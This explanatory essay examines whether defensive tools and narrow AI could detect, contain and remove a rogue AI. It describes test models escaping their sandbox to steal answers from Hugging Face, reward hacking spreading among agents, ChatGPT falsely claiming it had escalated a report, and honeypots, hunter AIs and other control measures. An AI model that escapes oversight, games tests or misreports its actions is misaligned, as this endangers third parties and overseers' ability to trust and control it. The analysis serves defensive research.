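Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. If so, no step would give one country total power, and there would be less reason to attack. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while gathering better intelligence, keeping up in AI development and making their societies more resilient. His plan involves as much monitoring as MAIM, but he wants the information to reassure each side. The plan would do less than MAIM to stop a country that was about to lose control of a superintelligence.

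### Protecting the sheep or hunting the wolves

Buterin objects to the approach of finding and stopping dangerous actors. In a passage that Kokotajlo quotes, he writes that defence should "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less. He complains that people who discuss Bostrom's hypothesis often assume that only a dominant power with universal surveillance could keep the world safe. He argues that in a world without such a power, trying to create one would alarm everyone else, and that a powerful AI could take over a central defence system and use it to attack.

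Clean air and secure software carry less of this risk, as long as different people control them in different places. An AI would gain little by taking over one building's air filters, but taking over a global police force would give it cameras everywhere and the authority to arrest anyone who tried to stop it.

Kokotajlo's comparison with murder, which societies handle mainly by catching murderers, shows that protecting victims can't be the whole answer. But police usually catch murderers after the crime, and society survives because one murderer kills few people. No police would be left to investigate a successful AI takeover, so they would have to act in advance, which requires much more surveillance and produces more false accusations. A superintelligence might also control the police, which murderers rarely do. Kokotajlo's reply therefore doesn't answer Buterin's worry about capture,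 at least if the search begins after such an AI exists. Police who look for unauthorised projects before then have a much easier job, because they face only people and weaker AIs.

Kokotajlo says the international regulation he favours would create a single dominant power only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. A commenter, Noah Weinberger, replied that the Council is a discouraging model, since the United States and China can both veto its decisions and are the leading rivals in AI. The two countries could still make a treaty with each other, as the United States and Russia have done on nuclear weapons, but each would have to trust the inspections.

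### The danger of permanent tyranny

Even a system that no AI ever captured could be a disaster if the wrong people ran it. The economist Bryan Caplan made this argument in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Totalitarian governments have often softened when an old leader died and the successors lost faith in totalitarianism, partly because they could see freer countries doing better. Improved surveillance could help rulers find and remove potential reformers. A world government would also leave no freer country for comparison, so a totalitarian world government with improved surveillance might last indefinitely.

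People who favour surveillance as a protection against AI recognise much of this danger. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might enable "an unshakable totalitarian regime". Bostrom writes that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. He also accepts that a system on standby has risks, and quotes a warning that cameras in people's homes could operate lawfully for years, activated only by warrant, and then prove too powerful when someone less scrupulous took control.

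*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticises Bostrom's argument on these grounds. When a commenter pointed out that Bostrom himself discusses the dangers, the essay's author conceded that it had been "a little sloppy" to describe the proposal as a cure for everything. The disagreement is therefore about how much weight to give the risk of tyranny.

Bostrom has two replies to those who treat the risk of tyranny as decisive. The first is that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might reduce that risk overall, by preventing a cruder one that frightened governments would rush into after a disaster. The second is that the protection might be worth it even if the project raised the risk. The first reply is convincing only if the project keeps its safeguards during a crisis, because otherwise a frightened government inherits a better surveillance system. The second depends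 on probabilities that nobody knows, and a mistake in either direction could be permanent.

Structured transparency is meant to reduce the risk of abuse, but its safeguards can also keep the system from operating in an emergency. Suppose five independent bodies must all agree before the system can operate, and a would-be tyrant has a 20% chance of controlling each one. The chance of controlling all five is 0.03%. But if each body also has a 10% chance of refusing or failing to respond in an emergency, the system will stay off in about 41% of emergencies. Requiring fewer approvals would make it more dependable in an emergency but easier to abuse.

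Monitoring AI chips and data centres would be much less useful to a tyrant than monitoring people, because a register of chips does not show who criticised the government or attended a protest. As long as a dangerous AI requires a large data centre, governments could therefore get some of the protection that Bostrom wants with far less risk of the tyranny that Caplan fears. If better methods let people build such an AI with a few ordinary computers, that option would disappear.

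## Would defensive tools arrive and spread in time?

Air filters, secure software and chip registers protect people only once someone has built and installed them. Buterin and Kokotajlo agree that defences have a better chance the later superintelligence arrives, so they disagree partly about when it will arrive. They also disagree about whether the defences will come first, which matters because a tool that arrives a year after the AI it should stop is useless.

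### Three possible orders

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares three hypothetical paths to AGI. In the first, a silent intelligence explosion, AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve itself very quickly. AGI then arrives in a world much like ours, with the same institutions and few new defences. People who expect this path should prepare to automate safety research and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown.

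In the second path, a turbocharged economy, AI systems take on larger and larger tasks, research speeds up but still needs people, and societies learn by trial and error to handle agents of roughly human ability. When AGI becomes possible, the world already has experience with many advanced technologies. It may also have mass unemployment, different people in power and governments that cannot keep up with industry.

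On the third path, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. Forethought calls this "epistemics first" and compares the AI to infrastructure in the background. By the time AGI arrives, people who use the right systems understand their situation better than anyone can today, and very large-scale coordination may be feasible. If the change goes badly, many people will have AI assistants that mislead them.

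The second path would do the most for physical defences, because it supplies the factories and the practice. It would also supply robots and automated offices that a rogue AI could take over. The third path would help people decide which defences they need, if the assistants are honest.

Forethought is not persuaded by two reasons for preparing only for the first path, which looks the most dangerous. The first is that AGI might come too fast for anything else to change beforehand. Forethought responds that technology rarely advances in huge jumps, so systems short of AGI should be able to change a lot, and that people can adopt a technology quickly once it is good enough. The second is that few other people would be working on the problem, so each person's work would count for more. Forethought doubts that those who want to help are well placed to do so in a silent explosion.

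Events since then fit none of the paths neatly. Dario Amodei, who runs the major AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI models could write hardly any usable code four years earlier, but by June 2026 were writing most of the code such companies use. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the evaluation group METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. So AI research is speeding up early, as on the first path, but the explosion would hardly be silent, because chief executives are writing about it publicly.

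Forethought also argues that people can change the order by investing in some technologies before others, encouraging hospitals or ministries to adopt them, and slowing the adoption of the rest. If a silent explosion is likely but not inevitable, speeding up coordination tools could move the world onto a safer path. It adds that only people alive before the first big change can influence it, whereas huge amounts of AI labour may go into the problems that come afterwards.

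Developing the right tool early is not enough if the wrong people get it first. When the essay was discussed on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter pointed out that governments would probably have tools for strategic insight before the public did. An authoritarian government could use them to make its power permanent without deceiving anyone, and the public might never learn that the tools existed. Another replied that it matters how far the same tool can be used to counter its misuse. Checking whether a proposal concentrates power is often easier than designing one that does, which favours defenders if they can see the proposal. But a skilled schemer can make it hard to know what to check for.

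### Building a defence and installing it

A defence can exist for years and protect almost nobody. Suppose an attack becomes possible on a certain date, and people begin work on a defence some time before. The period in which they are vulnerable is

exposure = time to build + time to deploy − warning time,

or zero if the result is negative. Imagine a device that detects engineered viruses in the air. Engineers need 4 months to design it, installers need another 18 to put it in every airport, station and hospital, and work begins 6 months before anyone can make such a virus. The exposure is 4 + 18 − 6 = 16 months.

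An AI that halved the design time would only cut the exposure to 14 months, and one that designed the device instantly would still leave 12. Halving the installation time would cut it to 7 months, so for a slow, physical defence like this one, having many electricians to install it would help more than having a brilliant inventor.

The formula is too pessimistic because it counts people as unprotected until the last device is working. If devices are installed at a steady rate, a ninth of the sites will have one when the attack becomes possible. Installers who begin with the most important tenth of sites will finish those a few days before then. Buterin's suggestion that politicians, civil servants and key programmers get defensive AI first relies on the same reasoning.

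Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but deployment to be the slow part of most uses, because society can change only as fast as people and organisations do. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They suggest working on such bottlenecks, and ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing. They also call resilience the most neglected part of the defence against AI risks. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they expected the use of AI in safety-critical areas to lag decades behind its invention.

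This slowness also limits a hostile AI, because an intruder can control little in a hospital that has not automated its wards. But it limits defenders more, because a vaccine needs trials, a licence and the public's consent, while an attacker can release a virus without any of these.

Organisations deploy defences fastest when they build them for their own systems. In late 2026 Anthropic moved staff to security work and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic didn't have to persuade a customer, a regulator or another company's engineers. Most software isn't owned by the organisation that builds its defences, and fixes for it spread much more slowly.

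### How much a six-month lead matters

In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Kokotajlo wrote that trustworthy AIs would probably lose to a misaligned AI that was six months ahead of them. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader throughout the takeoff, but he expected the work of making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months.

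Davidson answered that both a takeover and the rollout of broad physical infrastructure would take years, so a six-month delay seemed fine. An AI would have to wait for mines, factories and power stations before it could have a robot army.

The formula shows where each of them is right. Suppose only an AI as capable as the attacker can design the defence, and the trustworthy AI reaches that level some months after the hostile one. The warning time is then the time the attack takes to prepare, minus the lag. With invented figures in months:

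| Attack | Time to prepare it | Time to build and deploy the defence | Exposure with a 6-month lag | Exposure with a 3-month lag | Exposure with no lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot army | 24 | 22 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Break-in to computer networks | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

A six-month lag leaves a short gap in the defences against the robot army at the end of its long build-up, and partial defences might already cover most of that gap. The same lag triples the exposure to the break-in, which is over before the defenders' AI exists. An AI that could choose would presumably choose the break-in because it is quicker. However, the break-in might not be enough on its own, because an AI that had crippled the world's computers would still need people to run its power stations until it had its own robots.

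Davidson's answer also requires somebody to use the two years. In *AI 2027*, people help to build the robots because they trust the AI, so nobody treats the factories as a warning. Missing the warning matters less for defences that people want for other reasons. A city might install air filters because of influenza, and a government might protect its networks from China, even if neither suspects its own AI.

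Measuring a lead in months can also mislead. Buterin explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if every AI improves exponentially, the ratio between the leader's ability and everyone else's stays constant, but if growth is faster than exponential, that ratio grows. For instance, if ability doubles every six months, a company six months ahead stays twice as capable as its rival. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. In the worst case Buterin describes, whoever first finds some "magic leap" uses it to find all the other improvements before anyone else.

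Kokotajlo's argument therefore depends on a fast takeoff as well as a quick attack. The evidence on speed is mixed. METR's finding means that Anthropic now makes almost as much progress in six months as it would in a year without AI's help. But when Kapoor and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research by themselves, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. It seems that AI speeds up research that people direct but can't yet do it without them.

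Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a version of the scenario in which the defences work. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck on the AI analysts meant to protect decision-makers from persuasion. Nobody in the scenario can build them until 2028, and by then the leading company's AI may already be undermining anyone who tries. To avoid this, Buterin's plan has to start with defences that don't need superintelligence, such as ultraviolet lamps.

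### A defence that nobody had ready

Yudkowsky had not yet read Buterin's essay, but he asked anyone who expects defensive AI to stay ahead where the AI was that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He doubted that societies prepare in this way at all. Even after Covid-19, he wrote, they did not shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in defences.

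AI-induced psychosis is an informal name for cases in which a person develops or deepens delusions while talking to a chatbot. It appears to be rare but real, and 61% of the cases at one large medical centre involved people in their first episode of psychosis (Dolan, 2026, *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*). In an analysis of delusional users' conversations, chatbots frequently reinforced the users' beliefs, including dangerous ones (Dupré, 2026, *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*).

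For nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged a user, Allan Brooks, to believe that the world's fate was in his hands. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of their conversation and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to him. OpenAI therefore already had a way to detect the problem, but either it was not running the tools on live conversations or nobody acted on the flags in time.

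When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for review and that his distress automatically triggered an internal alert. People who believe a problem has already been reported have less reason to report it themselves.

More than a year after Yudkowsky asked his question, the American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026) reported that psychologists were still pushing for safeguards for vulnerable users, so any that companies had built by then had not satisfied them.

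The example is good evidence that defences do not appear just because the technology for them exists, but it is weaker evidence about defences in general. Few people saw this harm coming, so there was almost no time to prepare. Someone with a delusion is also unlikely to look for a tool that would challenge it, so the job falls to the company whose product did the damage. Software security has neither problem, since companies have known about hackers for decades and willingly pay to keep them out. Defences against a rogue AI fall somewhere in between. Writers were warning about rogue AI before chatbots became popular, but no customer has yet lost money to one, and a company selling AI has little reason to advertise protection against its own product.

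### Narrow tools or restricted general models

Drexler expected a collection of specialised services to come before any powerful general agent, and that order would give defenders a head start. But in computer security at least, defenders now rely largely on general models that a company assigns to one task. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own models did much of the work of finding its 18,000 issues. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the same AI systems that create the risks are likely to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built or maliciously used AI.

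This makes defensive tools faster to build, because a company that already has a strong general model may need only instructions, access and some testing to turn it into a flaw-finder. But it also removes the defenders' head start, since attackers can use the same model to find flaws on the same day. The defence is also only as trustworthy as the general model it relies on, which is the situation that worries Kokotajlo.

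Separate tools still matter when the hard part of a task lies outside the model. A better language model cannot sequence a virus without laboratory equipment or watch a street without a camera. In these fields, existing equipment can give defenders a head start, although general models may soon interpret most of the data.

If defence depends on general models, it matters who can get a good one. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and adapt it, so no company can withdraw it or secretly change it afterwards. Local defences of the kind Buterin wants would probably rely on such models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far they lag behind closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.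 The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a government that distrusted Chinese models would be about twice as far behind.

Other measures give longer lags than Kimi's. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete and estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. In cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*; Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026).

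| What was compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| General ability, best open-weight model (Raschka) | 93 days |
| General ability, best American open-weight model (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | about 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |

The lag between closed and open-weight models can help or harm defenders, depending on who is attacking. If the attackers are criminals using an open-weight model, companies with access to the best closed models have six or seven months to find and fix their flaws before the same ability is free to everyone. If building and deploying a software defence takes six months, the invented figure used here, they would finish just in time. If the attacker is the leading closed model itself, the lag harms anyone who relies on open-weight tools, because those tools are six or seven months behind the attacker.

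Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the second kind of lag is probably longer than the table shows. Holding back a model for safety reasons lengthens that lag further. For example, Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models, which keeps them from criminals but also from outside defenders.

### Buying time

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, that companies must improve their models more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". The sequel that November included a proposal for a legal waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

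The proposal would delay using a new model to help build stronger ones, while leaving its other uses unrestricted. It aims to change the order of events as well as their speed. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own, and Parekh notes that the new model can still be used for safety and security work during the wait. Defenders would therefore have the strongest available tool for a while before it was used to help build a stronger model.

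How much this helps depends on how many waits there are. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of AI would pass before Anthropic could no longer stop its own systems. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, less than three months, and he thinks six generations may be far too many to hope for. The same calculation for the longer wait gives a better result:

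| Wait per generation | Total over six generations | What remains of a 16-month exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | about 13 months |
| 60 days | 360 days | about 4 months |
| 90 days | 540 days | none |

These totals assume that progress towards more capable models stops during the waits, and that people use the time to install defences. With only two generations to go, even 90-day waits would leave about 10 months of exposure. Waiting also doesn't help with defences that nobody has started to build.

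Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop, whatever its competitors do. Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Competition also limits how long one company can wait alone. According to Parekh, Amodei notes that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A 90-day wait could use up a company's whole lead over its American rivals. Several companies would then be within Kokotajlo's three months of one another, but this would help only if those catching up were at least as careful as the one that waited.

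A law binding every American company would avoid this problem, but passing one is slow. Amodei writes in his June essay that Congress can take several years to act, which is long enough for AI to go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

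## Could narrow AI find and stop a rogue general AI?

If laws and defences come too late, people will have to deal with a rogue AI that is already loose. In the invented five-step plan, the defenders won as soon as they detected the AI. Real defenders would have to notice that something is wrong, attribute it to an AI, stop the AI from spreading, and remove it from every system it has reached. If each of these four tasks independently had an 80% chance of success, the defenders would complete them all only about 41% of the time.

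Narrow AI already helps people notice attacks, and it is starting to help them identify who or what is behind them. Companies can contain an AI that depends on their computers, but there are only proposals for removing one that has spread around the world.

### Noticing an intruder

The most informative case so far came in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines. Over a weekend, the agent took many thousands of actions, collecting credentials and moving into several internal groups of computers.

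Hugging Face's monitoring system uses language models to sort security alerts, most of which are false alarms. It flagged the break-in because several alerts were related. Staff then had AI agents go through a log of more than 17,000 events. Within hours, instead of the usual days, they knew the order of events, which credentials the intruder had touched, and which of its actions were decoys.

The staff had first tried leading commercial models for this work, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and they advise other companies to have such a model ready before an attack.

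Hugging Face published its account on 16 July without knowing which model had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attackers were its GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some of their usual refusals reduced, and the models had left the test environment to steal the answers from Hugging Face's database. They were therefore a rogue AI in the full sense, although they were only trying to pass a test.

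The case is good evidence that AI can help people notice an intruder of this ability. It is weaker evidence about an AI willing to hide for months, since these models went straight for the answers. They also had a weekend inside Hugging Face's systems. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

Known cases are also a biased sample, because researchers can study only the intrusions that someone noticed. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure, if accurate, includes only the incidents OpenAI detected.

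Attacks by people using AI agents provide more evidence. Switzerland confirmed its first five in November 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure, though without major disruption. Victims reported the attacks voluntarily, so others may have gone unreported.

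Italy's computer security agency observed that each action by such an agent looks like ordinary traffic. Defenders can recognise the agent from the wider pattern: the source, frequency and sequence of its requests, and the volume of data it transfers. An employee's account opening one file is normal, but the same account opening 400 files in alphabetical order at three in the morning is unusual. Narrow AI is well suited to finding such patterns in millions of records.

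Today's AI-run attacks are often easy to detect afterwards. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. But a criminal who can attack thousands of websites at once loses little if some of the attacks are detected. A rogue AI that needed to survive would have much more reason to avoid detection.

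### Working out who is responsible

People who know they are under attack still have to decide whom to respond to. In 2025 RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency to see how American officials might make that decision. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four sessions in which 50 people in all played the president's senior national security advisers. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

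The players first learned of a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks worldwide, and nobody knew who was behind them. In the second round, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents were spreading through the world's digital systems and had started to take over factories. They did not communicate, so their motives were unknown.

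Attribution became the central difficulty because the best response to one culprit ruled out the best response to another.

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves around Taiwan | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

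A government that mobilised against China in the first week would find it hard to ask for China's close cooperation a week later. The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as hardening critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. They also wanted a back channel to China set up before any crisis.

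Many of the officials thought that the United States could not cope with such an attack at present, and that if a rogue AI had caused it, an effective response might be nearly impossible. RAND decided how far the agents had spread, so this is little evidence of how likely such a disaster is, but it does show what experienced officials think they lack. For example, they wanted to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, but noted that most people with the skills to do so work for private companies.

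In the game, the players were given the answer after a week. In the Hugging Face case, the answer took about as long and came from OpenAI, whose models were responsible. If OpenAI had not noticed or had kept quiet, Hugging Face might still be looking for a criminal gang. According to Smalley, California also alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about all its known incidents. OpenAI's customers and others on the internet might need that information to recognise the next incident.

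Clues in the attacker's software can mislead investigators. In the automated attack that Otto describes, Google inferred from comments in the code that the hackers spoke Russian. It was right not to name a group or a state, since any capable language model can write comments in Russian.

### Decoys that identify the attacker

Honeypots are one way to get better evidence. Security researchers have long used these decoy computers, which look valuable and vulnerable, to attract and record intruders. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr (2024) gave decoys hidden instructions that a language model might follow, and analysed the timing of intruders' actions. In about three months the decoys recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential AI agents.

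Most alarms would be false, as they would be for spies watching for rare dangerous projects. A detector that wrongly flagged only one in ten thousand of the other attempts would raise about 813 false alarms in addition to flagging the eight possible agents.

AI attackers are much more common now, and they have become better at ignoring planted instructions. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of trap. A decoy offers something an attacker wants, such as credentials, but releases it only after the visitor explains in writing the change it is making. Models word and organise these explanations differently, so a classifier can compare the text with samples from known models. The decoy also prompts the visitor to say which model it is, and a surprising number of agents answer truthfully.

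Together, the two methods identified the right model out of 15 candidates about 90% of the time. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the names were no longer useful, but the models' writing style still helped identify them.

This works only for models the defenders have samples of. OpenAI's research prototype was for internal use only, so an outsider's classifier would have had nothing to compare it with. Attackers may also recognise the trap. Pasquini and colleagues mention an agent that identified 97% of open-source decoys when its instructions included the telltale signs, and 19% when they did not.

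Knowing which model is behind an attack also doesn't answer the question that troubled RAND's players. If a decoy identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Sol, the attacker could be a tool under a criminal's control or an agent that has escaped from its developer. In 2024 there were so few AI attackers that researchers could have examined each one closely. A rogue agent can pass as a criminal's more easily as criminals use more agents.

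### Containing it

Containment has to be fast. Microsoft described an AI-assisted attack on an internet provider in which the intruder planted hidden remote-control programs on three servers within 13 minutes (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026). At that pace, the intruder would compromise about 14 servers if a manager took an hour to approve a shutdown. Switzerland's cybersecurity agency says the attacking AI agents change their methods when defences respond.

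Software can cut off a suspicious machine in seconds, but a false alarm may shut down a hospital's computers. The players in RAND's game wanted to disconnect only the riskiest systems but did not know which those were. They also doubted that the government could coordinate a shutdown with all the companies that make and operate these systems.

Decoys can also help. Some generate new files and services during an attack to keep the agent busy and away from the real target. If the agent is fooled, the defenders gain time without having to switch anything off.

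Companies that supply attackers with AI or computing power have the simplest way to contain them, which is to close their accounts. They may also see the attacker's instructions, which a victim cannot. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had detected an espionage campaign carried out mostly by its own Claude models. SecurityBrief US reports that Google disrupted several AI-assisted campaigns by disabling the accounts behind them. In one intrusion, the attacker used a victim's cloud account to rent computers and asked for more graphics chips to run AI on. OpenAI could likewise deactivate its prototype after the attack on Hugging Face.

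All of this depends on the AI running on a provider's service. If the AI had copied itself onto stolen machines in dozens of countries, no provider could stop it by closing an account.

### Removing it

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do quickly and alone if a rogue AI had spread around the world and was an imminent threat to humanity and the American government. Vermeer's earlier work with Heitzenrater looked for safeguards that would hold against any intelligence, but this paper assumes that the safeguards have failed.

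One option is to use what he calls tool AI, meaning narrow AI with little or no agency. He describes two designs.

**Digital vermin** are programs that would compete with the rogue AI for computing resources by copying themselves onto as many machines as possible and filling the processors with useless calculations. They would need advanced hacking ability and would have to modify themselves quickly enough to settle in new systems and survive the AI's countermeasures. Ideally they would have a kill switch so that people could get their computers back, but Vermeer treats it as optional because the AI might discover it and turn the vermin off.

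**Hunter/killer AI** would search for the rogue AI and delete it. It would need the same hacking ability, enough strength to defeat an adaptable opponent, and either reliable human control or goals that matched people's.

Vermeer thinks the hacking ability needed to hunt a rogue AI would be available, since a rogue AI that could spread around the world would show that such ability existed. He is much less sure that an AI built to hunt it could be both strong and controllable. A hunter that must wait for permission before each step will probably lose to a rogue AI that doesn't, but one with as much independence as the rogue AI may go rogue too. This is a practical version of Carlsmith's worry that only a superintelligent agent could stop another.

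Digital vermin have a similar problem, which is easy to miss under Vermeer's definition of tool AI. A program that spreads across the world and rewrites itself to survive may be narrow, but it is hard to call restricted.

The hunter's best chance of winning is to have more computing power. A rogue AI might have to take processing time from scattered devices while contending with their defences, whereas a government could give the hunter whole data centres. If its restraints made the hunter only a tenth as effective as the rogue AI per unit of computing, it would still be five times as strong overall with 50 times as much computing, but only half as strong with five times as much.

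That calculation assumes that more computing power can make up for less ability, which may not be true against a superintelligence. The advantage would also disappear if the rogue AI had taken over data centres. The defenders' tools would also have to get into the machines that the AI controls, which it may have secured against intruders. Hackers already fight over machines in a crude way. One of the scripts that Google found in the automated attack erased remote-control programs left by rival attackers, though those programs did not resist removal.

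Removal also has to be almost complete, because a single surviving copy could spread again. If a hunter has an independent 99% chance of cleaning each infected machine, it has a 37% chance of cleaning all of a hundred machines and less than a 1% chance of cleaning all of five hundred. Removal is therefore much easier when containment has kept the number of infected machines small.

Even the small Hugging Face attack took time to trace. The company closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. On 28 July, twelve days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI reported that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services.

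### Compared with the alternatives

Vermeer considers tool AI more likely to work than the two other global options he examines, largely because those look so bad. One is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground to create electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings would shield many computers, including those in data centres, but the power grids that people depend on might fail. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

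The other option is to shut down the internet. The United States would need to control either the large network companies, many of which are foreign, or the 12 organisations that run the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Controlling the root servers may be easier because nine of the 12 organisations have their headquarters in the United States, but a capable AI could probably manage without website names. A shutdown would also cripple banking, transport and emergency services, and at best it would stop the AI from spreading further. People would still have to remove the AI, and they would have to organise that work without the internet.

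Tool AI would do less damage than pulses or shutdowns and could in principle eliminate the rogue AI. But this comparison makes it look better than it should, because engineers know a lot about the flaws of pulses and shutdowns, while nobody has built a tool AI for this purpose whose flaws they could study. Vermeer calls the tools highly speculative. He concludes that no existing technical option is likely to be reliable, that governments should agree on plans before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would be the obvious thing to try while an AI was still in one place.

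### Would AI defenders stay reliable?

Defending against an attack that takes thousands of actions over a weekend requires many AI defenders that work together and read one another's reports. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives some reason to worry about such teams. In 17 experiments, Vaid gave about 20,000 agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Agents could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or dishonestly, by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

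Of agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents who could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer turned down 171 out of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

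A defending agent might cheat by declaring a server clean without checking it. Suppose that three agents must each check every server, so an infected server gets through only if all three skip it. If each agent independently has a 7% chance of skipping a check, all three skip it 0.03% of the time. But if agents copy the shortcut 94% of the time when they see another agent get away with it, all three skip the check about 6% of the time, which is only slightly better than the 7% for a single agent.

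Those rates may not carry over to security work, because they come from programming problems and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The agents were also taking a forbidden shortcut, which is very different from helping a rogue AI that tries to recruit the systems pursuing it.

Some of Vaid's results are encouraging. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest teammate cut this to 12, and a second cut it to 2. All 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule when they moved on to a new problem. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also cites a study by other researchers in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so relying on one developer's models would be unwise.

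Defenders could instead have models from different developers check the same server without seeing one another's answers. Hugging Face got some of this independence by accident when it investigated an attack by two American models. The commercial models' filters blocked its requests, so it used a Chinese model.

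## Does AI make software safer faster than it makes attacks easier?

Removing a rogue AI from thousands of machines would be much harder than keeping it out. An AI can sometimes get into a computer with a stolen password or an insider's help, but otherwise it needs a flaw in the software, such as a missing check that lets an attacker run commands on a server through a web form.

AI has become very good at finding software flaws. On CyberGym, an academic test, language models found fewer than 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The same model can find flaws for a criminal, a software company or a rogue AI. An attacker then needs only a way to exploit one of them, while a defender has to confirm that each flaw is real, tell whoever maintains the software,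 wait for a repair and get everybody to install it. So far AI has helped much more with finding flaws than with the rest of the defender's work.

### Finding flaws

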